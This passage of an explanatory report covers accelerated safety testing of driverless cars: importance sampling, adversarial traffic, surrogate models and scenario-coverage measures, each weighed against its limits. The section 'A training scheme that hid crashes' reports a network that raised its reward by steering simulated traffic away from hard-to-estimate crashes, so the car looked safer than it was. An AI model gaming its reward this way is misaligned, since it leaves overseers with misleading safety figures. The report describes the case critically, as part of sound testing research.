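The method of fitting can make this worse. Ordinary lane changes vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so a single curve fitted to all of them mostly reflects ordinary driving and can be badly wrong in the tail. The 2017 study therefore fitted separate curves to the ordinary and extreme parts of the data. Its crash probability was 0.74 in a million lane changes. The 2016 study used the same recordings, but its 47 million miles correspond to about 6.2 million lane changes, which implies a crash probability of about 6.7 in a million, nine times as high. The two studies may have simulated different cars, so the curves may not explain the whole difference. Still, a ninefold gap is far outside any interval implied by either study's 20 percent target.

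Crash records can also be used to correct how a simulation models rare events. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a test that an independent body could run before a large launch, using importance sampling in traffic with many vehicles. Because traffic learned from ordinary driving may have the wrong crash rate, they make the simulated drivers commit human errors. At each time step, every vehicle has a small chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The researchers run the traffic, compare the mix of crash types with real records, and raise or lower the chance of each kind of error, by no more than a factor of two per round, until the simulated mix matches the real one.

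This is better than extending a curve because it ties the crash rate to real crashes. The tuning has the same limitation as Yan and colleagues' roundabout model, since the records describe crashes between human drivers. A tuned simulation can match the number of rear-end crashes, for example, but have the wrong speeds and gaps leading up to them. Those details determine whether a car that reacts faster than a human could have avoided the crash.

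### Crashes that the tests miss

Importance sampling can also miss failures in ordinary situations, even when the traffic model is perfect. Suppose the car in the example has a software fault that makes it crash in certain cut-ins of severity 2, which make up one in 100,000 of all cut-ins. Its true crash rate is now 13 times the original figure. But the engineers draw severities with a mean of 14, and their 1,800 tests have less than a 1 percent chance of including one of these cut-ins. They would almost certainly report the original rate, with the same narrow interval. If one of these cut-ins turned up, it would have a weight of 2.2 and would multiply the estimate by about 1,500.

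The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, because rare huge overestimates balance the many underestimates, but an engineer who runs the test once will probably get an underestimate. The 115 million crude runs would have included the fault more than 1,000 times. Accelerated testing works well when engineers know roughly which encounters are dangerous, as with a braking system that fails when it runs out of time, but poorly for a car that might brake for a shadow or overlook a vehicle in plain view. Every test programme should therefore include some ordinary encounters, although a few thousand of them would probably also miss a one-in-100,000 fault.

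The search itself can cause the estimate to miss some crashes. If a batch happens to contain no crashes in some part of the distribution, the update formula sets the test probability there to zero, and no later batch will include that part. The 2017 study prevented this by keeping a minimum share of the tests, such as 1 percent, in every part.

If the naturalistic distribution leaves out an event, f(x) is zero for that event, and so is the likelihood ratio. The event would therefore add nothing to the estimated crash rate, even if engineers staged it in every test and the car crashed each time. To count it, they would first have to add it to the traffic model and specify how often it happens, which is a separate problem when nobody has seen it.

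The 2016 model leaves out some ordinary events. Its vehicles cut in at a constant speed and never brake afterwards. The researchers also dropped the 230,000 lane changes in which the gap was not closing, so the model has no driver who pulls in quickly and then brakes for a queue ahead. The simulated car has no cameras or radar that could miss the other vehicle. The model cannot produce crashes from any of these causes, however many times it is run.

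## Does accelerated testing still work in dense traffic?

The lane-change studies involved one other vehicle for a few seconds. In real traffic a car may have eight vehicles around it, whose drivers make decisions throughout the drive. Importance sampling fails if engineers apply it to all of those decisions at once. It works if they change only the few decisions that matter, but they have to know in advance which ones those are.

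### How the weights get out of hand

The likelihood ratio of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for every decision by every vehicle. Suppose eight vehicles each make one decision a second for 20 seconds, or 160 decisions in all. At each decision, the driver has a 1 percent natural probability of braking hard, which the engineers raise to 10 percent. A decision to brake hard then has a ratio of 0.1, and any other decision has a ratio of 1.1.

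A typical test contains 16 hard brakings, which gives it a weight of about one ten-billionth. The weights have to average 1, so a few tests must have weights far above 1. In ordinary traffic, 98 percent of these 20-second stretches would contain no more than four hard brakings, but only about one test in 4,000 has so few. Those rare tests carry 98 percent of the total weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether any of them ends in a crash.

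Suppose a crash depends on only one of the 160 decisions. Making hard braking ten times as common at that decision cuts the number of tests needed by a factor of ten. But the same change at each of the other 159 decisions multiplies the average squared weight by 1.09, and together these changes raise the number of tests needed by a factor of about 900,000.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, state the general rule. If γ is the crash probability, the variance of a single weighted test is at least

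γ² × (e^D − 1)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the perfect test distribution and the one in use. D grows in proportion to the number of vehicles times the number of time steps, so the variance grows exponentially.

### Changing one vehicle at a time

Feng and colleagues address this problem by letting every vehicle in their simulation behave naturally until a critical moment, when only one changes its behaviour. They chose this approach because about 91.5 percent of American road deaths in 2018 came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles. They call the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

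Each simulated vehicle chooses among 33 manoeuvres every second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. For each manoeuvre u in traffic situation s, the program calculates

criticality = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u)

The first factor is exposure, how often drivers make the manoeuvre in the recordings. The second is challenge, the chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the car under test. A manoeuvre that nobody makes has a criticality of zero, even if it would certainly cause a crash, and so does a common but harmless one. The program adds up the criticality of each vehicle's manoeuvres and picks the vehicle with the highest total. If every total is zero, all the vehicles carry on as normal.

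The challenge depends on how the car under test will respond, but an outside tester usually can't inspect its software. The researchers therefore used a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the car that combined a car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, with a rule for changing lanes. They estimated the challenge in car-following situations by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. This took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For more complicated situations, they predicted the surrogate's next move and reused the car-following results.

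Because the surrogate can be wrong, the tester does not rely on criticality alone. The chosen vehicle draws its manoeuvre from a mixture:

q(u) = ε × P(u | s) + (1 − ε) × criticality(u) / C

where C is the vehicle's total criticality and ε is the mixing weight, the share of natural behaviour. The table shows an invented case with three possible manoeuvres and ε set to 0.5.

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Crash chance with the surrogate | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
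|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9899 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.255 | 0.039 |
| Cut in | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

The cut-in is now 2,500 times as common as in real traffic. The other vehicle still carries on in about half the tests, each with a weight of 2, so the tests can reveal crashes in that case even if the surrogate wrongly rules them out. If ε were zero, the other vehicle would never carry on in a test, and the estimate would miss those crashes. The mixture also keeps the weight from any one critical moment below 1/ε.

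The protection is weaker for rare manoeuvres. If the surrogate could always avoid the cut-in, the cut-in's criticality would be zero, and the test would include this dangerous manoeuvre once in 20,000 critical moments, compared with once in 10,000 on the road.

### What the method saved

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars in 400-metre motorway drives. One used the same kind of driving formulas as the surrogate, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. In each mile, the researchers changed about six of the 350 to 380 manoeuvres that nearby vehicles made, or 1.5 to 1.7 percent. Each test therefore averaged only one or two changes, so few weights were multiplied together.

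For an estimate accurate to plus or minus 30 percent, the formula-driven car needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, or about 500 times fewer. The trained car needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, or about 6,000 times fewer. It crashed in 4.6 percent of the accelerated tests, although in ordinary simulated traffic it went 1.54 million miles between crashes. After weighting, the rates for all five types of crash matched those from ordinary traffic to within the precision of the tests.

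The size of the saving is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times with three different mixing weights, the average saving ranged from 240 to 390 times for the formula-driven car and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the trained one. Some of this variation comes from the mixing weight, but some may come from the stopping rule. Testers stop when the measured spread of results is small enough, but the spread can look small until a crash with a large weight turns up.

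### Learning only from dangerous moments

The 2021 method uses one fixed mixing weight for every critical moment, though some moments matter more than others. A neural network could learn when to make the dangerous move, but in a setting with many variables, dangerous events are so rare that most of the data contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

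A network learns by using batches of examples to calculate how to adjust its settings. If only one example in a million is informative, the rest add noise. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the calculated adjustment is then at least a million times as large as it would be with only the informative examples. The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

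Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023) dealt with this by editing the training data. They removed every moment at which no manoeuvre by another vehicle could noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joined up the rest. The training updates from the removed moments would have averaged out to zero, so leaving them out reduces noise without biasing what the network learns.

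One experiment rewarded a network for making the eight nearest vehicles cause a crash. The network learned to cause crashes when trained with dense learning, which discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps, but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The network had a different task for estimating crash rates. It controlled only how often the most critical vehicle made its dangerous move, and its reward rose as the variance of the estimated crash rate fell. The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within plus or minus 30 percent.

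| Simulated traffic | Tests in ordinary traffic | Accelerated tests | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Busy roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |

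These counts leave out the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. The factor is probably smaller for 25-kilometre trips because a long drive has more critical moments, and each one adds another ratio to the product. Even so, plain importance sampling could not come close to cutting the number of tests for a whole commute by a factor of 940. A second simulated car, tested in the same trained traffic without retraining, still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests.

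The check against ordinary traffic has limited precision because few of the tests ended in a crash. For the two-lane highway, the researchers ran 234 million ordinary tests. At a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million, these contained only about 37 crashes, enough to confirm the overall rate to within roughly 27 percent at 90 percent confidence. Each comparison by crash type or impact speed is based on even fewer crashes.

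### A training scheme that hid crashes

Feng and colleagues also found that on-policy training, in which the network learns from traffic that it controls itself, made the car look safer than it was. This traffic produced more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress. But when the researchers used the finished network to estimate the crash rate, their estimate was too low.

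This happens partly because a network that never tries a certain dangerous manoeuvre gets no data showing that it should. The reward makes this worse, because every crash lowers it by an amount that depends on the crash's weights. The network can therefore increase its reward by steering traffic away from crashes that are hard to estimate, and the measured variance then falls because those crashes are missing.

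The solution was off-policy training, in which the data come from a rule that the network cannot change. At each critical moment, the most critical vehicle made the dangerous move with 1 percent probability and otherwise behaved naturally. With this rule, the estimate agreed with the one from ordinary traffic.

The researchers detected the error only because they had also run the ordinary crude Monte Carlo simulation. A developer would use accelerated testing to avoid running that simulation, and so could easily miss the same mistake. One partial safeguard is to run both methods on a deliberately weakened version of the car, which crashes often enough for crude Monte Carlo to give an answer with little computation.

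### A real car among virtual vehicles

The same team then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two Michigan tracks, a 4-kilometre highway loop and the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The track was otherwise empty. A simulator generated the surrounding traffic, received the real car's position by radio and sent back the positions of the virtual vehicles, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The car could therefore brake for virtual vehicles, and crashing into one did no damage.

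The crash rate estimate was precise to within plus or minus 30 percent after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues calculate that the same precision in ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests respectively, more than 100,000 times as many.

These savings are the largest in the study, but the traffic was also the least realistic. With their full traffic model, the team would still have needed around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so they replaced it with simpler driving formulas with some added randomness. The car received the other vehicles' positions directly instead of detecting them with its sensors. The experiment shows that a real car can take part in an accelerated test and that its steering and brakes can affect the result, but the crash rates apply only to the simplified traffic.

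### When the surrogate is the wrong car

All these savings depend on a reasonable guess about which manoeuvres endanger the car under test. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) simulated a car overtaking two others and based this guess on a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car under test. The estimate failed to converge to the true crash rate. The surrogate avoided some of the situations in which the car under test crashed, so the method rarely tried them.

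The mixing weight kept the estimate unbiased in theory, but most finite sets of tests will contain too few of the missing crashes, as with the software fault in ordinary cut-ins.

Averaging three surrogates with different driving styles fixed the problem. The estimates then agreed with ordinary simulation for all three cars tested, but the acceleration factor was only 27 to 36. Adjusting the mix of surrogates to suit each car raised it to between 43 and 46. The traffic situation differed from those in the earlier studies, so the factors aren't strictly comparable, but it seems much of the saving can disappear when testers don't know the car well.

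Yang and colleagues prove that their adjustment works if every situation that is dangerous for the tested car is also dangerous for at least one of the surrogates. Nobody can confirm this for software they can't inspect. A developer is in a better position than an outside tester, because the previous release is probably a good surrogate for the next one. That advantage is smallest when a release fundamentally changes the driving software, which is also when new failures are most likely.

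In Liu and colleagues' 2026 proposal for independent testing, the surrogate is a model of a human driver. Testers can therefore use one surrogate for every manufacturer's car, but this assumes that automated vehicles get into trouble in the same situations as people. The proposal cites a finding that more than 90 percent of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, the surrogate would often not classify the moments before a crash as critical. The method would then leave the traffic natural at those moments, and such crashes would occur no more often than in an ordinary simulation.

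### Searching for failures without estimating a rate

Many test programmes have the simpler aim of making the car fail. In adversarial search, software varies the traffic to bring the car as close to a crash as possible, regardless of how often such traffic occurs. The 2023 experiment with eight controlled vehicles used this kind of search. In one of the crashes it found, three vehicles worked together to box the car in. Three strangers would hardly ever do that by chance, so the crash is of very little use for estimating risk on the road, though it may reveal a weakness in how the car plans its escape.

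In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) searched for failures in a cruise-control system that had learned to drive by trial and error. Each test consisted of four numbers: the starting speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, the gap between them, and the speed the vehicle ahead was changing to. One of their search methods, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose a next test that might produce a shorter time to collision than any before. The researchers then retrained the system on the failures, which greatly reduced its collisions.

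Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable path to a failure. A program chooses disturbances one step at a time, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in a sensor reading. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for each unlikely disturbance. Knowing the most probable path helps engineers decide what to fix first. But the probability of one path is not the crash rate, because there may be thousands of others that the search never tried.

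Adaptive multilevel splitting, another method that Dagdanov and colleagues describe, searches for danger in stages and also estimates the probability of a crash. If one encounter in ten brings the vehicles within four seconds of a collision, one in ten of those comes within two seconds, and one in ten of those ends in a crash, the crash probability is one in 1,000. Each stage needs only enough tests to measure a probability of one in ten.

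In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) warn that adversarial tests are biased towards rare unsafe cases, and propose a way to compare two cars without estimating either one's crash rate. They train another vehicle to drive as aggressively as it can without causing a collision. The safer the car under test, the more aggression it should tolerate. They tried this on two versions of the Intelligent Driver Model that differed only in their minimum gap (10 or 20 metres). As expected, the aggressive vehicle learned to brake harder in front of the car that kept the larger gap. A regulator could use the test to rank cars, but not to determine whether either of them is safer than a human driver.

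A failure search suits a developer who is still fixing faults, because one crash is enough to reveal a fault and the developer doesn't need to know exactly how often it occurs. To decide whether to release a car, or to compare it with human drivers, engineers need a failure rate, and estimating one requires a trustworthy model of ordinary traffic. A search that finds no failures can't replace that estimate, because it may have missed them. But an estimated rate can be accurate overall and still miss a fault that affects one car in one unusual street layout.

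### From simple formulas to full driving software

As in the 2016 lane-change study, agreement between accelerated and ordinary simulation supports the weighting but not the traffic model. The 2021 model used recordings from dry highways in daylight. Its vehicles made their choices independently of one another, completed every lane change within a second and never braked harder than 4 m/s². Real drivers can brake almost twice as hard in an emergency, which is one of the main ways they endanger the car behind. Feng and colleagues checked that the simulated speeds and gaps matched the recordings, but did not compare the simulated crash rate with real crash records.

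Simulated traffic has since become more realistic. For tests reported in 2026, Liu and colleagues built a virtual copy of Mcity with six signalled intersections and three roundabouts. They adjusted the human errors in its traffic until there were 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The simulator, TeraSim, can also produce chains of unlikely events, which *TeraSim* (2025) describes as especially good at revealing weaknesses. Cui and colleagues found many artefacts among TeraSim's hard-braking events but apparently none among its collisions, which makes the crash rate somewhat more credible.

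The system under test was Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source software. Over about 3,500 laps, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The human figure probably leaves out many minor bumps that the simulation counts, but this could explain only a small part of the gap.

The laps also revealed faults nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In other cases, the car didn't slow for drivers who were plainly about to pull out in front of it, because it had right of way. It also stopped in the middle of a left turn to yield to a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions didn't account for traffic signals.

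This is convincing as a way to find faults in complete driving software, but it is a weaker test of the acceleration itself. A car that crashes every 330 miles would have about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, enough to estimate its crash rate to within 30 percent at 90 percent confidence. A car as safe as a human driver would need 10 million miles for the same precision. The method matters most for cars that safe, but their remaining crashes are rare and may have different causes from the surrogate's.

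Simulation speed also limits the testing of complete driving software. The 3,500 laps took about 936 hours on several cloud servers, even though the researchers skipped perception and gave the software the true positions of all other road users. Simulating cameras and lidar would take more computing and introduce the sensor-realism problems described earlier. Liu and colleagues name sensor realism and the behaviour of simulated people as the two main gaps between their results and real driving.

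They also ran a separate pass-or-fail test of 14 basic skills, with 33 to 99 cases of varying difficulty for each. A single collision meant failing that skill. Autoware.Universe passed six, including stopping at a red light and responding to a vehicle cutting in. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79 percent of cases. This kind of score is easier to explain to the public than a weighted crash rate, but it doesn't show how often the car would meet each situation.

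In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) applied failure search to more advanced software, testing Baidu's Apollo system in scenarios based on real Chinese crashes. The search covered 97 percent of the crash scenarios and 92 percent of the near-crashes, more than random testing or a genetic algorithm. These percentages measure coverage of a chosen set of scenarios, not a crash rate.

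The commercial system in Liu and colleagues' study was version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, in a Model 3 that used its own sensors on the Mcity track. Robotic platforms moved a dummy car across its path in a left turn and a dummy child into the road. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each kind, at about 20 mph. Liu and colleagues meant this as a demonstration and did not estimate a crash rate for the car. A car with a 10% chance of failing each case would still pass all ten about a third of the time.

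## How can anyone tell whether a scenario library is complete?

By checking its library against its own road tests, Waymo found that the library lacked a quarter of the crashes its test drivers had averted. That check could not reveal situations the test drivers had never met. Developers therefore also calculate coverage, the share of a defined scenario space that their tests or data have reached. "Full coverage" can mean three different things, depending on what the tester compares:

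| Claim | What the tester compares | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the library | Tests run, against scenarios in the collection | The library has no cars reversing out of driveways |
| The library covers the recorded data | Scenarios, against the recordings they came from | All the recordings come from Phoenix, so none has ice |
| The data cover the operational design domain | Recordings, against the conditions the developer has listed | The data include snow and cyclists, but no cyclists in snow |

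A developer can check the first two claims using only its own files. The third concerns the outside world, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concedes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation in an operational design domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) also points out that a car has to be safe in the conditions it meets, which may differ from those its developer designed it for.

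### A perfect score from nine tests

The simplest coverage measure divides the range of each parameter into bins and counts the bins that contain at least one test. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it to assess simulated encounters that a language model had written as computer code. The system under test was the built-in autopilot of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They counted bins for five parameters:

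| Parameter | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car under test | 20 to 50 km/h | 7 |
| Speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | 5 |
| Angle of approach | 30 to 100 degrees | 8 |
| Starting distance | 10 to 50 m | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 0 to 5 s | 6 |

For each of the five parameters, they divided the number of bins tested by the number defined, then averaged the results to get an index. Their 1,024 runs reached all 35 bins, so the index was 1.0, which they describe as 100 percent coverage of the parameter space.

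The five parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 joint combinations. Even without repeats, 1,024 runs could cover only 6.8 percent of them. Only 512 of the runs involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest had no pedestrian speed to vary, so the true maximum is probably 3.4 percent. Nine runs could produce a perfect index if each started from a different distance and together they used every value of the other parameters. Hand-written scenarios scored 0.68 in the same study, but an engineer who knew the formula could easily have raised that to 1.0.

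Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87 percent of the critical combinations, such as high speed with little time to collision. This figure is more useful, but readers can't check it because they don't say how many combinations they considered critical.

The index also leaves out everything outside the table, because a coverage measure can only show gaps in variables that someone has included in the description. The table's top speed is 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h), slower than most cyclists ride. Weather and lighting are missing too, although the researchers varied both, and the simulated car sometimes detected people late in rain and low light and had to brake sharply. The index would still have been 1.0 if nobody had simulated any rain. If rain had been included as a sixth parameter and every test had been dry, it would have been 0.92.

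### Counting combinations

A stricter measure counts the combinations of two, three or more parameter values that appear in at least one test. The table shows this measure for the same five parameters, assuming 512 tests with randomly chosen values.

| Values taken together | Combinations | Tests needed to cover them all | Share covered by 512 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | 9 | 100% |
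| Two | 485 | at least 72 | nearly 100% |
| Three | 3,325 | at least 504 | 77% |
| Four | 11,274 | at least 3,024 | 20% |
| Five | 15,120 | 15,120 | 3% |

Covering every small combination takes relatively few tests because each test contains many combinations at once. A set of tests designed to include every combination of a given size is called a covering array. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that applied this approach to Baidu's Apollo driving software. It found cases in which the software hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) describes how to measure the coverage of combinations in any existing set of tests, including a library built from recordings.

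The American standards institute NIST found that one or two parameters caused most software failures, and that progressively fewer involved three, four or more. In several studies, tests covering all four-way to six-way combinations of parameter values found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. If failures in driverless cars follow the same pattern, testers don't need to run all 15,120 combinations.

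A system that learns to recognise objects from images may fail only when more than three conditions coincide. Whether it detects a silver trailer, for example, may depend on the trailer's colour and shape, the height and direction of the sun, and the distance. A test set that covers every combination of values for any three parameters could easily miss such a failure. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) acknowledges that a fault may depend on more parameters than the test set combines, and says testers usually add other methods such as random sampling. Testers also have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into bins, so a test set can count as complete even if it misses a failure between two tested values.

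### Tags, clusters and graphs

Parameter bins work for one kind of encounter, but a library holds many kinds, each with its own parameters. One solution is for experts to sort scenarios into categories, such as cut-ins, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". De Gelder and colleagues measure whether each category contains enough scenarios with each tag. For L tags and C categories, let N(l, c) be the number of scenarios in category c with tag l, and let n be the number that the tester wants. Then

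coverage = Σ min(n, N(l, c)) / (n × L × C)

where the sum runs over every pair of tag and category. Taking the smaller of n and N prevents thousands of ordinary car-following scenes from making up for a missing type of cut-in.

They tried this with 18 tags and 10 categories on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. The tester chooses n, the minimum number of scenarios required for each pair. Every pair had at least 10 scenarios, so coverage was 100 percent for n = 10. Their published counts give about 97 percent for n = 100 and 88 percent for n = 1,000.

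All 18 tags describe the type, position, speed or manoeuvres of vehicles. In the six-layer model that PEGASUS uses, they belong to the layer of dynamic objects. The score would therefore be the same whether or not the recordings included rain, darkness or roadworks. Full coverage may also be impossible, because a car can hardly cut in on a single-lane road, so someone has to decide which empty pairs are gaps and which could never happen.

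In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) instead used a neural network to find categories. The network compresses three seconds of movement by up to nine vehicles into a short code, then matches it to the nearest of a fixed number of standard codes. Scenes matched to the same standard code form a cluster, and these clusters can include patterns that no expert thought to name. But the network receives only positions and speeds, so identical movements on a wet road and a dry one end up in the same cluster.

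*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each moment of traffic as a graph. The points are road users, and the links show which of them are following each other, driving in neighbouring lanes or travelling in opposite directions. Unlike a table of parameters, a graph can hold any number of road users. The researchers defined 18 small patterns by hand, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, and used a program to search every scene for them.

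The patterns covered 62 percent of the points in the graphs. The other 38 percent may be dangerous or ordinary arrangements that nobody defined, and the percentage doesn't show which. Each graph also showed a single moment and recorded each vehicle's speed but not its braking, so a car ahead that was about to stop looked the same as one that wasn't.

However scenes are described, a person or a model has to label them correctly. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) worked with 90,000 scenes from the fleet of Nuro, an American self-driving company, and trained an AI model to check each one for 68 types of traffic conflict. On 2,000 test scenes, the model matched the full set of reference labels 76 percent of the time. Averaged across groups of conflicts, it missed about 18 percent of the conflicts in the reference labels, and about 14 percent of the conflicts it reported were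 false. False reports matter more for coverage, because a single one can make an empty category look filled. The conflict types also come from a study of human drivers, so a mistake that only a machine would make may not have a category.

### The same tests with a different score

Changing the categories can change a coverage score even when the tests and recordings stay the same. De Gelder and colleagues found that their 10 categories covered about 75 percent of the recorded time. Adding an eleventh category they considered, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised the figure to 100 percent. The addition is reasonable, since a car with nothing ahead of it often has little to react to. But using only two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also give 100 percent and reveal almost nothing about what had happened.

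Finer categories have the opposite effect. Chandra Shekar and Arab used seven values for the car's speed, 5 km/h apart. Steps of 2.5 km/h would have given 13 values, and tests at the original seven would have covered only 54 percent of them. Adding a yes-or-no variable for rain would double the number of combinations and halve the share covered by the same tests.

Whether a set of recordings is complete also depends on how finely its scenes are clustered. Roßberg and colleagues estimated how many scenes a tester would need to be 95 percent sure of having seen every category, including an undiscovered one that made up one scene in 1,000. With 64 categories, the tester would need 3,853 scenes, fewer than the 9,841 they had used for training. With 128 categories the number rose to 29,986, and with 253 it rose to 35,773, both far more than the training set contained.

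These numbers are rough, because the researchers ran far fewer repetitions than their precision target required. They also selected the scenes so that about two-thirds led to a lane change, far more than in ordinary motorway driving. The direction of the effect is still easy to explain, because splitting categories produces some very rare ones, and it takes a lot of data to be sure of seeing those.

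A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to keep categories broad, which may group scenes that need different responses from the car. Roßberg and colleagues found that more categories described the recorded scenes more accurately, but they had no reliable measure of the right number. For testing, a category is narrow enough if the car handles everything in it equally well, but testers can't know that in advance because they are still looking for the car's failures.

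### How developers decide when to stop

*In the Driver's Seat*, the 2026 interview study that also covered simulator realism, asked practitioners how they judge whether they have tested enough. Song and colleagues interviewed nine people, including testers, engineers and managers, with two to 12 years' experience of automated driving. They worked in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, five of them for vehicle manufacturers with more than 10,000 employees and one for a company with no more than ten. Each interview took 45 to 75 minutes and followed nine open questions. The researchers then grouped the answers into themes they had not set in advance.

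None of the participants had an established way to tell when a scenario library covered enough. They could keep adding scenarios from recordings, experts and AI tools, but they found rare or unexpected situations especially hard to anticipate. They used coverage figures alongside other criteria, such as performance targets and certification tests. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when the answer was unclear, and two said that time and resources limited how much they tested. Two also checked whether the car kept behaving as expected as it accumulated miles. One of them described staged releases with mileage targets, which bring back some of the road driving that scenarios were meant to replace.

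Practitioners at one carmaker raised similar concerns. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked four of them for open questions about testing, and six of the 12 questions they proposed were about completeness. Five practitioners then rated the list, and one of the two top-rated questions was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, in which a neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-designed stages.

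One literature review found 16 studies on ways of testing end-to-end driving systems, all of which generated dangerous scenarios, but only one study on completeness. The review excluded work that was not specifically about these systems, so it understates how much research on coverage exists. Still, the one study on completeness did not settle what coverage target to set, how much coverage is achievable, how to measure it or how it relates to safety.

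Cui and colleagues propose a stopping rule for tests in generated worlds. A tester may stop when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of valid failure, the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate is small, no required category is empty, and the share of simulation artefacts is low. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting runs, but it can show only that a particular simulator has stopped producing anything new. Tests in a simulator that never produces black ice could meet every condition, unless ice were a required category.

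### Finding gaps and comparing libraries

Coverage measures are much better at finding gaps than at proving that none remain. A library with no cyclists in snow has a real gap, even if its description leaves out other things.

Mühlenstädt and Bause used their graphs to compare 2,050 scenes from CARLA with 17,000 recorded in six American cities. In one pattern, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection, which can suddenly expose the car behind to whatever was in front of that vehicle. This pattern appeared in 8.2 percent of the recorded scenes but only 0.3 percent of the simulated ones. Simple car-following appeared in 32 percent of the recorded scenes and 42 percent of the simulated ones. Even within patterns found in both sets, some speeds common in the recordings were rare in CARLA. Engineers can act on these differences without knowing whether the 18 patterns are a complete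 list.

Gaps in a library can also guide data collection. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) proposes that researchers list the scenarios they need, check which ones existing recordings contain, and choose new recording locations and conditions to fill the gaps. This is more efficient than driving until the missing cases happen to occur, but it finds only cases on the list.

The order of the checks matters too. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which follows European aviation guidance, first tests whether the data are representative, then whether they contain every required combination. Fixing unrepresentative data means adding more, which changes the mix of combinations and invalidates any earlier check of them. A driving library can fail just one of the checks, for example by containing every required combination but far too many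 motorway scenes, or by having realistic proportions but no cyclists in snow.

Shared measures also let outsiders compare libraries. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the European project SUNRISE connects separate scenario databases through a common interface. A user can select tests from several of them and judge how well the selection suits a given operational design domain. A fair comparison also requires the databases to define their categories the same way. If one counts a cut-in as soon as a car starts to drift and another only once it crosses the lane marking, the first will contain more cut-ins from identical traffic.

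## What can the scenarios already seen say about those not yet seen?

Coverage measures find gaps in a list, but ISO 21448 also requires evidence about situations that are on nobody's list. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), to give the standard its title, covers hazards that arise without a component failure. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise its requirements. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with invented examples:

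| | The system copes | The system behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
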